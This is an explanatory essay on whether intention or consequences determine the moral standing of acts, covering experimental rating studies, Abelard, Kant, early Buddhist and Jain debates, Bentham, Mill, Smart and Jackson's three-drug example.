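# Intention and consequences in the moral evaluation of acts

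## What is being judged, and by what

When people judge an act morally, they look mostly at what the agent was trying to do and what happened as a result. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much each should count. Some hold that only the intention bears on whether an act was right, some that only the consequences do, and many that both do. Much of the disagreement depends on what the words mean, since "intention", "consequence" and even "wrong" have several senses.

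The problem appears in four versions of one story, which differ in what Grace believes and what happens to her friend. The two are visiting a chemical plant, and Grace puts a white powder into her friend's coffee. In the first version, she knows that the powder is poison and her friend dies, so this is murder. In the second, she believes it is poison, but it is sugar and her friend is unharmed, so this is attempted murder. In the third, she believes it is sugar, but it is poison, and her friend dies by accident. In the fourth, she correctly believes it is sugar, and her friend is unharmed.

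In *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* (Kronbichler, Stelzig-Schöler and colleagues, 2021), people rated how permissible the act was in each of 24 stories built this way, from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The average ratings below come from the study's comparison group of 32 healthy men.

| | The other person dies | The other person is unharmed |
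|---|---|---|
| The agent means to kill | Murder: 1.2 | Failed attempt: 2.2 |
| The agent means no harm | Accident: 4.4 | Ordinary act: 6.2 |

The murder and the ordinary act are easy to judge because intention and result are either both bad or both harmless. In the failed attempt and the accident, they conflict. If only intentions count, the failed attempt is as bad as the murder and the accident is as innocent as the ordinary act. If only results count, the accident is as bad as the murder and the failed attempt is as innocent as the ordinary act. The men in the study leaned towards intention, judging the accident far less harshly than the attempt, but they did not treat the accident as innocent. People seem to lean the same way outside the laboratory. Young and Saxe (2011) point out that we generally forgive a hunter who aims at a bird and hits his partner, and that the law is lenient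 with him too, but that a hunter who aims at his partner is treated more harshly.

### Ends, means, side effects and motives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes an everyday act that illustrates all the terms. Alice meets a runaway teenager who asks for money to get home. She buys a bus ticket and puts the teenager on the bus.

Alice's end, what she ultimately wants, is for the teenager to be safe at home. Her means is what she brings about to achieve it, which is getting the teenager on the bus with a ticket. She intends both, since an intention is whatever an agent is trying to bring about, either as an end or as a means. Suppose the ticket takes the last of Alice's cash, and she knows she will have to skip lunch. Going hungry is a side effect, a result she foresees but wants neither as an end nor as a means. Her motive is the feeling or reason that moves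 her to have the intention. It might be pity, while someone else could buy the same ticket for the same end out of a sense of duty.

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, drew most of these distinctions in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) using one example, in which Sir Walter Tyrrel shoots King William II of England while hunting. Bentham varied only what was in Tyrrel's mind. If Tyrrel never thought of the king, the killing was unintentional. If he wanted the king dead purely out of hatred, the death was his end. If he wanted to plunder the body, the death was a means. If he was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king, and shot anyway, Bentham called the death "obliquely" intentional. In this report's vocabulary, that last death is a side effect, and Tyrrel did not intend it. Whether this difference should matter morally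 is a separate and much harder question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that an army that calls civilian deaths a side effect of its bombing may still be responsible for them.

Motive and intention are easy to confuse, partly because we use "why did you do it?" to ask about either. Bentham treated motives as the causes of intentions. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, gives two reasons to distinguish them. First, fine weather can move me to go for a run, but I cannot intend the weather. Second, the same intention can have opposite motives. Two doctors might each give a lethal drug to a terminally ill patient at the patient's request, one out of concern that the patient should die with dignity and the other out of hatred. Both intend to give the drug, and both may intend the death.

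### Which consequences

The consequences of an act are what it brings about, but there are several ways to count them. If the teenager dies in a freak bus accident, the death is an actual consequence of Alice's buying the ticket. It is not a foreseen consequence, meaning one she had in mind when she acted. She thought that the teenager would get home and that she would miss lunch.

The value of an act's expected consequences is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a safe return is worth 100, a fatal crash is worth minus 1,000,000, and the chance of a crash is one in a million. The ticket's expected value is then 0.999999 × 100 − 0.000001 × 1,000,000, or about 99. Buying it was therefore an excellent bet, even though the outcome was terrible.

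If we judge an act by its probable consequences, we must also decide whose information to use. The encyclopedia entry on consequentialism describes a family that eats rotten meat. Bob gives his children hamburger without noticing that it is rotten, though he would have noticed if he had paid attention, so their illness was foreseeable but not foreseen. His wife Carol notices the rot but serves the meat anyway, because she does not want to buy more and hopes nobody will get sick. She foresees the danger without intending any illness. Their son Don feeds the meat to his sister because he does not know that rotten meat is dangerous. He could not have foreseen the harm, so the expected consequences were fine given what he knew, but they were bad given what a doctor would know. All the children who ate the meat got sick, so a judge who looks only at actual consequences has no reason to treat the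 three cases differently.

### What the judgement is about

What we are judging matters as much as what we judge it by. "Grace did wrong" might be a judgment about any of four things: whether her act was permissible (not morally wrong to do), whether it had moral worth (the credit an act earns from the agent's reasons for doing it), whether she is blameworthy, or what the act reveals about her character.

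The answers can differ for a single act. Markoč imagines a man who sticks pins into a voodoo doll of an enemy, convinced that this will kill him. On Markoč's view the man acts permissibly, since pins in a doll hurt nobody, but he is to blame and his character is bad. Grace's failed attempt is similar, since all she actually did was sweeten a friend's coffee. Markoč's counterpart to the accident is a doctor who has good reason to think a treatment will help, but whose patients unexpectedly die of it. The doctor is blameless and shows no flaw of character. The treatment was permissible relative to the evidence but not relative to the facts. Some utilitarians judge Alice's case similarly and call her purchase "blameless wrongdoing", meaning a wrong act for which nobody is to blame.

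A morally required act can lack moral worth. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality requires, but the reasons it is required play no part in his decision. Immanuel Kant made this idea famous by arguing that only acts done *from* duty have moral worth, and that acts that merely accord with duty do not. As Markoč reads him, Kant did not mean that acts without moral worth were therefore impermissible. It would be very odd to tell the tyrant that he ought not to have spared the man.

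A judgement of character concerns what someone is like in general, not only the act at hand. That may be why people will criticise an agent over conduct they don't object to. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments of this kind. In one, participants thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with their own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they judged neither request wrong. In another, participants thought badly of someone who *wanted* to kill one person to save others, even when they thought the killing itself was right.

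### Arguments at cross purposes

Suppose one person says Grace did something wrong because she accidentally poisoned her friend, and another says she did nothing wrong because she had no way of knowing she was doing so. They don't disagree if the first means that, given the facts, the act was one to avoid, and the second means that Grace is not to blame.

Researchers have made the same mistake. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) reports that psychologists who followed Jean Piaget, the Swiss child psychologist, tended to ask whether someone had behaved badly or naughtily, and concluded that adults judge mainly by intention. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain one another's behaviour, asked about blame, responsibility and punishment, and concluded that adults look first for whoever caused the harm and only then at what that person intended. Cushman put both kinds of question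 to people about the same stories, asking some "how wrong was" the behaviour and others "how much blame" the agent deserved. Whether harm occurred accounted for 3% of the variation in the ratings of wrongness and 22% of the variation in the ratings of blame. So both groups were partly right, and they disagreed partly because they had asked different questions.

T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, in an exchange with Dancy, distinguishes using a moral principle beforehand, to decide what to do, from using it afterwards, to appraise how someone decided. He is criticizing the doctrine of double effect, which holds that we may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a great enough good, even though we may not intend that harm. Lillehammer, in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, reports Scanlon's diagnosis that the doctrine appeals to us only because we confuse two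 questions of this kind. Some defenders of the doctrine instead read it as a claim about blame, which makes it easier to defend but, for most of its critics, less interesting.

Even "permissible" has more than one meaning. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian usually credited with the doctrine of double effect, held that a soldier may kill an enemy but sins if he acts from private animosity. Markoč suggests that Aquinas linked an act's permissibility to whether it is sinful, that most secular philosophers who discuss the doctrine do not, and that some of the dispute comes from this difference.

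People who agree on every definition still disagree about whether a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, and about why certain acts are wrong when everyone accepts that they are. *Intention in Ethics* (Shaw, 2006) found no consensus on whether intention is morally relevant, or even on how to understand it. Clearer definitions will resolve only the second disagreement.

### Separating intention from consequences

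"You can't separate the intention from the result" is another remark that can mean several things.

It is hard to believe that we cannot tell intention and consequences apart even in thought. Bentham observed that you may intend to touch a man without intending to hurt him, and hurt him all the same. He also gave a stranger example, in which you run at a man to knock him down, someone steps in between, and you crash into the second man, who knocks over the first. You get the result you intended through a collision you did not intend. But being able to distinguish the two in thought does not show that the difference has any moral importance.

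The remark might instead mean that one cannot vary while the other stays fixed. Cushman's experiment depended on the opposite assumption. In one of the stories, Jenny is welding metal in a sculpture class while her partner holds the piece. The story has eight versions, which vary whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go in time. Cushman varied desire and belief separately because philosophers do not agree on a definition of acting intentionally. The design works, but it relies on luck to separate what Jenny wants from what happens. In ordinary life the two tend to go together. As Markoč acknowledges, a pilot who means to kill civilians will normally kill more of them than one who means to hit a factory. Philosophers get around this by stipulating that the number of deaths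 is the same, but our reactions to such cases may not fully reflect that stipulation.

Finally, the remark might mean that we cannot evaluate either one without the other. This claim is easy to confuse with the earlier ones, but it does not follow from them. A rectangle's length and width are different things, and you can change one without changing the other, yet you cannot say how much area the width contributes until you know the length. Perhaps intention and result combine in the same way, so that a death has no fixed moral weight until we know what the agent intended.

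The ratings people give look more like a sum of intention and result than a product. Cushman found that belief, desire and result made largely additive contributions, even to judgements of blame. In the study by Kronbichler and colleagues, a death lowered the permissibility rating by about 1.8 points when the agent meant no harm and by only 1.0 when the agent meant to kill. The smaller drop may be due to the limits of the scale, because a failed attempt to kill already scored 2.2 and the lowest possible rating was 1. These findings are evidence about how people combine intention and result, and people could be combining them badly.

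Bentham distinguished intention from consequences, and he varied Tyrrel's intention while keeping the king's death fixed, but he denied that an intention has any value of its own. He argued that, strictly speaking, only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, and other things are good or bad for their effects on pleasure and pain. On his account, we can call an intention good or bad only with reference to the consequences of the act or, more loosely, to the motive behind it.

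## The view that only the intention counts

Peter Abelard, a French logician and theologian, argued in *Ethica seu Scito Teipsum* ("Ethics, or Know Yourself"), a work of the late 1130s, that deeds have no moral value of their own. Whatever praise or blame we attach to a deed belongs to the intention behind it. Some 650 years later, Bentham held nearly the reverse, that an intention has no value apart from the pleasure and pain it leads to.

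### Abelard on consent

Abelard separates four things that people tend to lump together as sin: a bad disposition, a bad desire, consent, and the deed. He holds that only consent is sin. A bad disposition, such as a quick temper, is a defect that a man may be born with and has even when he is calm, just as a lame man is lame even when he is not walking. Desire is not sin either. Someone who sees the fruit in a neighbour's garden and badly wants it, but takes nothing, has not sinned, and Abelard thinks people earn credit by resisting such desires.

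A person can also sin without wanting to do the act. In Abelard's example, a servant runs from a cruel master who is chasing him with a drawn sword, and kills the master only when he has no other way to escape. The servant wanted to stay alive, which is no fault, and he did not want to kill anyone. But Abelard thinks he should have let himself be killed rather than kill, and that his sin was agreeing to the killing. Since an intention covers means as well as ends, the servant intended the death even though he did not want it.

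Abelard says that we consent to something wrong when we do not hold back from it and are fully ready to do it if we get the chance. He locates sin in this consent because sin is an offence against God, and nobody can harm God. The offence must therefore lie in contempt, which means going ahead with what one *believes* one should give up for God's sake. On this definition, sin depends on what the agent believes.

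If consent is the whole of sin, carrying out the deed cannot make the sin worse. One of Abelard's arguments for this is that the moral law would otherwise be impossible to keep. The law forbids a man to marry his sister, but he might not know who she is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard*, the example is twins who grow up ignorant of each other's existence, meet as adults and marry. Abelard finds no fault in them and concludes that "do not do this" must mean "do not knowingly agree to do this".

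In another argument, Abelard imagines two men who each resolve to build houses for the poor. One builds them, but robbers take the other's money before he can start. Abelard argues that if the finished houses made the first man better, then money could make people better. The rich could then become more virtuous than the poor simply by having more to spend, an idea he calls the height of insanity.

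Abelard's opponents replied that a good intention and a good deed are two good things, and so must be worth more than one. Abelard answers that two oxen are worth more than one ox but do not deserve a greater reward. He also denies that there are two goods to add, since we call a deed good only because it comes from a good intention. Similarly, in the phrase "a good man's son", the word "good" describes the father, not the son.

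In the book's best-known case, two men hang the same criminal, one out of zeal for justice and the other out of an old hatred. They do the same act, which justice requires, but one does it well and the other badly. Both intend the criminal's death, but they differ in their further ends and in their motives, and Abelard's Latin *intentio* tends to cover motives as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard (1079—1142)* explains the term as the agent's whole understanding of what he is consenting to, including his reasons and his goal.

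Abelard says that both men do what it is good to do, so he does not claim that the hateful hangman should have let the criminal go. When he calls deeds indifferent, he means that we judge them by whether someone does them well or badly, which is a different question from whether it is good that they happen. Tweedale (1998), in *Abelard, Peter (1079–1142)*, sums up the view as one on which merit and sin do not depend even on whether the deed ought to be done. So most of what Abelard says concerns blame and moral worth, not whether the hanging is permissible. The hateful hangman is in much the same position as Gibbard's tyrant, who spares an innocent man for the publicity.

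Abelard then applied his definition to the people who crucified Christ. If they believed that they were doing God's will, they showed God no contempt, and so in the strict sense they did not sin. He added that they would have sinned more gravely by sparing Christ against their consciences. But Christ had prayed for God to forgive them, and there is nothing to forgive where there is no fault. Abelard answered that Christ was asking God to spare them a bodily penalty, which God might have had good reason to inflict even though they were not to blame.

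### Why punish deeds at all?

That answer assumes that someone can reasonably suffer a penalty without being guilty, and Abelard thought human justice worked this way all the time. In one of his cases, a poor woman has too few clothes to cover both herself and her baby, so she takes the baby into her bed to keep it warm, falls asleep and smothers it. The bishop gives her a heavy penance. Abelard says this is to make her and other women more careful, not for any fault of hers. In another case, a judge knows that the accused is innocent but cannot refute the false witnesses against him, and the law obliges the judge to punish him.

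Abelard gives two reasons for letting human courts attend to deeds. Unlike God, people cannot see into one another's minds. They also need protection from one another, so they punish most heavily whatever does the most public damage. He remarks that we punish someone who burns down houses more severely than a fornicator, although God regards fornication as much worse. He describes this practice as prudent management, without claiming that it is strict justice.

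So consequences determine how much to punish, and intention determines how guilty someone is. This division fits the mother's case badly. Her penance can make other women more careful only if care would have helped. In that case she too could have been more careful, and it is less obvious that she did nothing wrong.

Bernard of Clairvaux, an influential abbot, arranged for a council to condemn Abelard at Sens in 1140 or 1141. Most of the nineteen condemned propositions concern the Trinity, Christ and grace, but three come from his ethics. One is that those who crucified Christ in ignorance did not sin, and that nothing done through ignorance counts as a fault. Another is that works make a person neither better nor worse. The third is that neither the deed, nor the will, nor desire, nor the pleasure that prompts it is sin. The first goes further than Abelard did. He excused what people do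 through "invincible" ignorance, which they could not have overcome, and his example was a hunter who shoots at an animal in the woods and kills a man he had not seen. The pope upheld the condemnation and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordered Abelard to be silent. Abelard died in 1142.

### Kant's good will

Kant took a similar view of results but did not base it on what God sees. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) begins by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. Courage and intelligence can do harm in the wrong hands, and a cool head makes a scoundrel more dangerous. A good will is good because of how it wills, whatever it achieves. Kant says that even if bad luck or a lack of talent kept it from achieving anything, it would still shine like a jewel. Abelard made the same point with his robbed builder. John Dewey, the American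 pragmatist, later objected that we call a will good only because of the results it tends to produce.

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult, but who does so because a reputation for honesty is good for business. His customers are as well off as they would be with a shopkeeper who was honest on principle. But he does not act from duty, so for Kant his honesty has no moral worth. If cheating became more profitable, the same motive would lead him to cheat.

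Even on this view, it is not enough to wish people well. Kant says that a good will is not a mere wish, because it involves using every means in our power. He later argues that anyone who wills an end must, if he is rational, also will the necessary means available to him. If I say that I want my sick friend to recover but can't be bothered to fetch the medicine, I am only wishing for the recovery, not willing it.

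Kant also places the worth of an act in its *maxim*, the principle a person acts on, and not in its purpose. We can usually write a maxim in the form "in this situation, I will do this in order to get that". Because it names the means as well as the end, a kind purpose is not enough to make it acceptable. Kant gives the example of a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay, knowing that he can't. His maxim is to make false promises when he is short of money. Kant asks whether everyone could act on it, and answers that nobody would then believe such promises, so making them would gain nothing. The maxim fails, and would fail in the same way if the man wanted the money for his sick child. The collapse of promising is a consequence of a sort, but Kant imagines it to test whether the maxim is consistent. He does not predict that this one lie will cause it.

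Kant did let actual results count when an act was wrong. In *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797), a murderer hunting your friend comes to your door and asks whether he is in the house. You lie and say no. Unknown to you, your friend has slipped out, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says that you may justly be held to account for the death, but that you would not have been answerable for whatever followed if you had told the truth. *The Metaphysics of Morals*, from the same year, gives the general rule that the bad results of a wrongful act can be charged to the agent, but the bad results of doing what one owes cannot.

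Kant held that lying to a murderer to protect a friend is wrong whatever the results, but that the results determine what the liar must answer for. Abelard would not have accepted even that as an account of guilt. If two people told this lie on the same maxim, but one's friend had slipped out of the house and was killed as a result, only that liar would have a death to answer for under Kant's rule. The rule is also oddly harsh, because meaning to save a life does nothing to excuse the liar. Kant therefore can't have believed that good intentions are all that matters.

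### Karma as intention

More than a thousand years before Abelard, religious teachers in India disagreed about whether a deed adds anything to the state of mind behind it. The word *karma* means action, and also the moral force of a person's actions, which shapes their future lives. In the *Nibbedhika Sutta*, an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha tells his monks that karma is intention, and that a person first intends and then acts by body, speech or mind.

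The Jains, whose ascetics take great care not to kill even insects, gave more weight to bodily acts. In the *Upali Sutta*, another early discourse, a Jain ascetic tells the Buddha that bodily acts are more blameworthy than acts of speech or mind. The Buddha replies that mental acts are the most blameworthy. Upali, a wealthy householder who supports the Jains, then comes to argue their side.

The Buddha asks Upali about a scrupulous Jain who crushes many small creatures as he walks back and forth. Upali says his teacher does not regard this as a great fault, because the man does not intend it. The Buddha asks what if he does intend it, and Upali says it is then a great fault. He also has to admit that his teacher classes intention as mental. The argument is good, but it proves less than the Buddha wants. It shows that intention makes a large difference to how bad the trampling is, but a Jain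 could accept this and still think the insects' deaths matter morally.

The Buddha's next argument is odder. He asks whether a man with a sword could turn everyone in the town of Nalanda into a heap of flesh in a single moment, and Upali says that not even fifty men could. But Upali agrees that an ascetic with psychic powers could reduce the town to ashes with one thought of hatred. If this shows that mental acts are worse than bodily ones, it does so because they can kill more people at once. The argument therefore relies on consequences and doesn't support the idea that only intention matters.

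Upali is won over, as one would expect in a Buddhist text. The *Sutrakritanga*, a Jain scripture, contains the Jains' version of the dispute. In it, a Buddhist says that someone who roasts a gourd on a spit, thinking it is a baby, is guilty of murder. Someone who roasts a baby, thinking it is a gourd, is innocent, and the dish would be fit for a Buddha to eat. The Jain replies that no decent person makes such mistakes. The passage is a caricature, but its two cases are exact examples of a failed attempt and an accident, and the Jain's reply contains a serious objection. People who know that they will be judged only on what they thought they were doing have less reason to check whether they are right.

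Under the Buddhist monastic code, results count as well as intention when one monk judges another, as they do in the courts Abelard describes. A monk who tries to kill a person and fails commits a lesser offence than one who succeeds, and a monk who kills by accident commits no offence.

### The careless and the sincere

The Jain's objection is easiest to assess in an ordinary case. Bob, who fed his children rotten hamburger without noticing the smell, meant only to give them dinner. He agreed to nothing he believed was wrong, so by Abelard's definition he did not sin, yet most of us think he was at fault and not merely unlucky.

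Abelard can partly account for this. He excuses only ignorance that a person could not have overcome, and Bob could have overcome his. He also recognises minor sins of forgetfulness, in which we know that something is wrong but do not think of it at the time. However, it is hard to say when Bob consented to anything wrong. If he had decided not to check the meat, we could blame him for the decision, but perhaps he never thought about it. Kant's remark about means gives a better answer. Someone who really wills that his children eat well takes the ordinary steps to make sure they do, and Bob's failure to take them suggests that he was only half trying. This does not cover a scatterbrained parent who tries as hard as he can. Someone who thinks that only the will counts should probably accept that this parent is not to blame, but still recommend that someone else cook.

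The sincere fanatic is a harder case, because he is clearly trying his hardest. Suppose a man kills preachers because he is certain that God wants him to. Kant discussed a similar fanatic, an inquisitor, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), and denied that he was entitled to his certainty. Kant argued that we know it is wrong to kill a man for his faith, whereas the belief that God has commanded it rests on people's interpretations of old documents. An inquisitor who acts on the weaker belief takes a grave risk of doing wrong. For Kant, then, the fanatic has also been careless, in his case about his beliefs.

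That is probably true of many fanatics, but it can't be true by definition, because some people reason as carefully as they can from what their teachers told them and still reach a monstrous conclusion. Abelard excuses them from blame but does not call their intentions good. He says an intention is good only if what the agent aims at really pleases God, as the agent believes it does. Otherwise unbelievers would have good works just as Christians do, since they are no less convinced that their works please God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the crucifixion, concluding that Judas was guilty because he knew he was doing wrong, while those who sincerely thought it right were blameless but not good.

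Abelard's reply deals with the fanatic by bringing in a standard outside the will. Two people can be equally sincere and careful, yet only one has a good intention, because only one happens to be right. Abelard had thought it insane for a man's merit to depend on whether robbers took his money, but his reply makes it depend on whether anyone taught the man the truth. He seems to have seen this and accepted it. He says that Cornelius, a pious Roman in the Bible, loved God and pleased God with his alms before he had heard of Christ. Yet if Cornelius had died before the apostle Peter came to instruct him, Abelard would not have dared to promise him salvation.

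One way to soften the reply is to choose a standard that anyone can apply for themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abelard relied on the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us, which he thought people could discover by reason alone. By this standard we could condemn a persecutor who would be outraged to be persecuted himself, but not one who sincerely believes that he too should die if he ever became a heretic. R. M. Hare, an Oxford philosopher, described a fanatic of this sort in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), a Nazi who would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish.

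On this reply, the actual results still don't count, and the man whose money was stolen keeps all his credit because he was aiming at something good. But we still need to know what makes an aim good. *Abelard's Intentionalist Ethics* (King 1995) describes Abelard as reversing the common principle that we should intend something only if bringing it about would be good. Abelard held that we should bring something about only if intending it would be good. This reversal works only if we can tell which intentions are good without first asking what it would be good to bring about.

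Abelard never fully explained how to do this. He planned a second book of the *Ethics*, on doing good, but its text breaks off after a page (Mann 2004). The first book contains a hint, in a passage on why adultery is worse than overeating. Abelard says that God's law punishes adultery with death but does not punish overeating, and that a sin is worse the more it injures the love of one's neighbour. The adulterer injures that love as soon as he agrees to the adultery, even if nothing comes of it. But it is hard to explain why adultery injures one's neighbour and overeating does not without mentioning how each affects other people.

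## The view that only the consequences count

If we cannot say what makes an aim good without mentioning how people would fare, then perhaps only how people fare matters. Consequentialists think so, and hold that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its consequences. The best-known version, utilitarianism, measures that value by the happiness or well-being of everyone affected.

### The argument

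We can set out the argument in three premises and a conclusion.

1. We can rank the outcomes of the acts open to an agent from better to worse.
2. An act is right exactly when no other act open to the agent would have a better outcome.
3. An intention makes an outcome better or worse only through its effects.
4. So an agent's intention bears on whether an act is right only when it changes the effects.

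The third premise follows from Bentham's view that only pleasure and pain have value in themselves. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* he applied this view to motives and concluded that no motive is bad in itself. He thought that even the pleasure a malicious man takes in his enemy's pain is good, considered apart from its consequences.

The word "would" in the second premise is necessary because an agent performs only one of the acts open to her. Hajek points out in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that only that act has any consequences, so its consequences are trivially both the best and the worst. We have to compare them with what would have happened if she had done something else.

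Most of the dispute is about the second premise. *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973) pairs essays by two philosophers, J. J. C. Smart, who accepted the premise, and Bernard Williams, who did not. Smart's main argument is that anyone who follows some other principle will sometimes have to allow misery they could have prevented. Kant's ban on lying to the murderer at the door is an example. When critics object that utilitarianism conflicts with our feelings about particular cases, Smart answers that benevolence towards everyone is a more secure starting point than those feelings, which old customs and false analogies may have distorted.

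Williams replied that I can think one outcome better than another without thinking it is my business to bring it about. Suppose I agree that it is better for more people to keep their promises, but keeping mine would lead several others to break theirs. I can still consistently believe that I should keep mine. This shows that we can deny the second premise without denying that some outcomes are better than others, though it doesn't refute the premise. We wouldn't have to be as strict as Kant, either. Williams thought it sensible to reject consequentialism and also to believe that any rule must give way when the consequences are awful enough.

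### Bentham on alarm

Bentham thought intentions and motives had no value of their own, but he wrote several chapters on them. Sverdlik, in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, explains that Bentham originally meant the book containing these chapters to introduce a utilitarian penal code. A legislator has to think about what an offender will do next, and intentions are a good guide to that.

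In *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act*, a chapter of the same book, Bentham divides the harm an act does into two parts. When a robber takes your money on the road, the primary harm is your loss and fright, along with the disappointment of the creditor you were about to pay. The secondary harm falls on people who only hear about the robbery. They become afraid to travel, which Bentham calls the alarm, and they really are more likely to meet a robber, which he calls the danger. One robbery can encourage another by giving people the idea and, if the robber gets away with it, by weakening their fear of punishment and shame.

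The amount of secondary harm depends on the offender's state of mind. If a bricklayer lands on a passer-by because a workmate shoved him off a house, nobody has any reason to fear the bricklayer in future. If a groom gallops round a corner in a busy street and rides someone down, people have some reason to fear him, and the more careless he was, the more reason they have. The secondary harm is greatest when someone does the harm knowingly and intentionally. Even if all three victims have the same broken leg, Bentham can say that the intentional attack did the most harm.

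Bentham thought about motives in the same way. He argued that a threat made during a robbery does more harm than the same threat made in a quarrel, because people are only sometimes angry but always want money. François Ravaillac, who assassinated Henry IV of France for religious reasons, did more harm than if he had been taking revenge, because "Fanaticism never sleeps". Bentham asked how likely such a man was to do it again, not whether he sincerely believed he was serving God, as Abelard would have.

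Intention therefore matters to Bentham mainly as a sign of what will happen next. Suppose a dying woman poisons her husband, everyone takes his death for a heart attack, and she dies the next day. Her act alarms no one, and she is no longer a danger to anyone. Bentham would have to say that she did no more harm than if she had poisoned him by accident. Most of us think the murder was much worse. A utilitarian can reply that our habits of blame have to suit the usual case, in which people find out and the murderer lives on. That explains why we condemn her, but not why we would be right to.

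### Mill and the drowning man

John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, set out his own version of the theory in *Utilitarianism* (1863), where he wrote that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". He added that an agent's motive has nothing to do with the morality of an act, though it has a lot to do with the worth of the agent. Someone who saves a person from drowning does what is right, whether they act out of duty or in the hope of a reward.

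A clergyman, J. Llewelyn Davies, objected with a story about a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him. The tyrant pulls him out, but only to torture him. Davies asked whether we should call that rescue morally right.

Mill answered in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant's act differs from a kind rescuer's, as well as his feelings, because his rescue is only the first step of something "far more atrocious than leaving him to drown would have been". Mill concluded that the morality of an act "depends entirely upon the intention", meaning what the agent wills to do. The motive affects the morality of the act only if it changes what he does.

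Abelard's two hangmen, one just and one hateful, intend the same hanging, so by Mill's test their acts are morally alike, and the hatred counts only against the man who feels it. The tyrant and the kind rescuer plan to do different things to the man they rescue once he is ashore, so their acts are not alike.

Mill's claim that morality depends entirely on intention is surprising from a utilitarian. He may have meant that we learn from the intention which results the agent is trying to produce, and that those results make the act right or wrong. (Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, counted every result the agent foresees as part of the intention.) On this reading, the tyrant's act is wrong because of the torture. But if the tyrant dies as soon as he has dragged his enemy ashore, and the enemy walks home, the actual results are good, yet the tyrant still acted wrongly by the footnote's test.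 Mill can say so only if he judges the act by the results it was likely to have, which the word "tend" in his principle allows.

### The doctor and the three drugs

In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) gives an example in which we must choose whether to judge an act by its actual or its expected consequences. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A is certain to relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which.

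Suppose, with made-up numbers, that partial relief is worth 80, a complete cure is worth 100, and John's death is worth minus 1,000.

| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

Drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −450.

Jill should obviously give John drug A. But if the right act is the one that actually has the best consequences, the right act is to give him whichever of B and C is the cure. Jill doesn't know which one that is, but she knows it isn't A, so she can be certain that the only sensible choice is wrong. This problem disappears if the right act is the one with the best expected consequences, because A's expected value of 80 is far higher than the minus 450 of B or C. With these numbers, B would be the better choice only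 if she were more than 98% sure it was the cure.

Smart avoided the problem by using two words. He called an act "right" if it in fact produces the best results and "rational" if it is likely to on the agent's evidence. For him, giving drug A is rational but wrong. He also warned that "likely" is easy to misunderstand. Drug B has an even chance of being the best choice and drug A has no chance, so a doctor who wanted the best chance of doing the best thing would choose B and quite possibly kill her patient. Smart had worded his principle in terms of this chance in the first edition of his essay, and he corrected it to say that we should maximise the probable benefit.

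This is partly a dispute about words, because we need both ideas. If Jill asks what she ought to do, a colleague who knows that B is the cure should say "give him B". It would be absurd to answer "give him A" on the grounds that her evidence supports A. When we ask for advice, we want to know what is actually best. But when nobody can tell us, we must rely on our evidence, and only expected consequences can guide us.

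Expected consequences may not guide us very far. Utilitarians often turn to them because critics complain that nobody can work out the actual consequences of everything they might do. Feldman uses Jill's case to argue that this doesn't answer the complaint. Jill's choice is easy because Jackson gives her three options and tells her what each might do. Someone wondering whether to change jobs would need a list of everything else she could do, with the possible results of each and their probabilities. Smart thought people should usually not try to calculate. He says a man who sees someone drowning should jump in without wondering whether he is saving a dangerous criminal, because saving a drowning person is almost always right.

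Consequentialists who use expected consequences judge acts by the agent's evidence, which brings them much closer to Abelard. On this view, Grace does wrong if she gives her friend sugar that she has good reason to think is poison, but not if she gives her friend poison that she has good reason to think is sugar. They also disagree with consequentialists who use actual consequences about Judith Jarvis Thomson's character Alfred, who gives his dying wife what he believes is poison and cures her.

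On this view, the agent's evidence matters but her intention does not. Suppose Jill hates John and would love to kill him, but gives him drug A because a nurse is watching. The expected consequences for John are the same as if she were fond of him. It also makes no difference whether Jill wants a result as an end, accepts it as a means or merely foresees it as a side effect. Only how good or bad the result is, and how likely, matters.

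### Right acts and good agents

If actual results decide what is right, people will often do wrong through no fault of their own. Smart accepts this and judges agents separately from their acts. He imagines a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 who jumps into a river to save a drowning stranger who turns out to be Hitler. On Smart's view, the man did the wrong thing. But the desire to save lives usually leads people to do the right thing, so Smart calls it a good motive and thinks we should praise the man and perhaps give him a medal.

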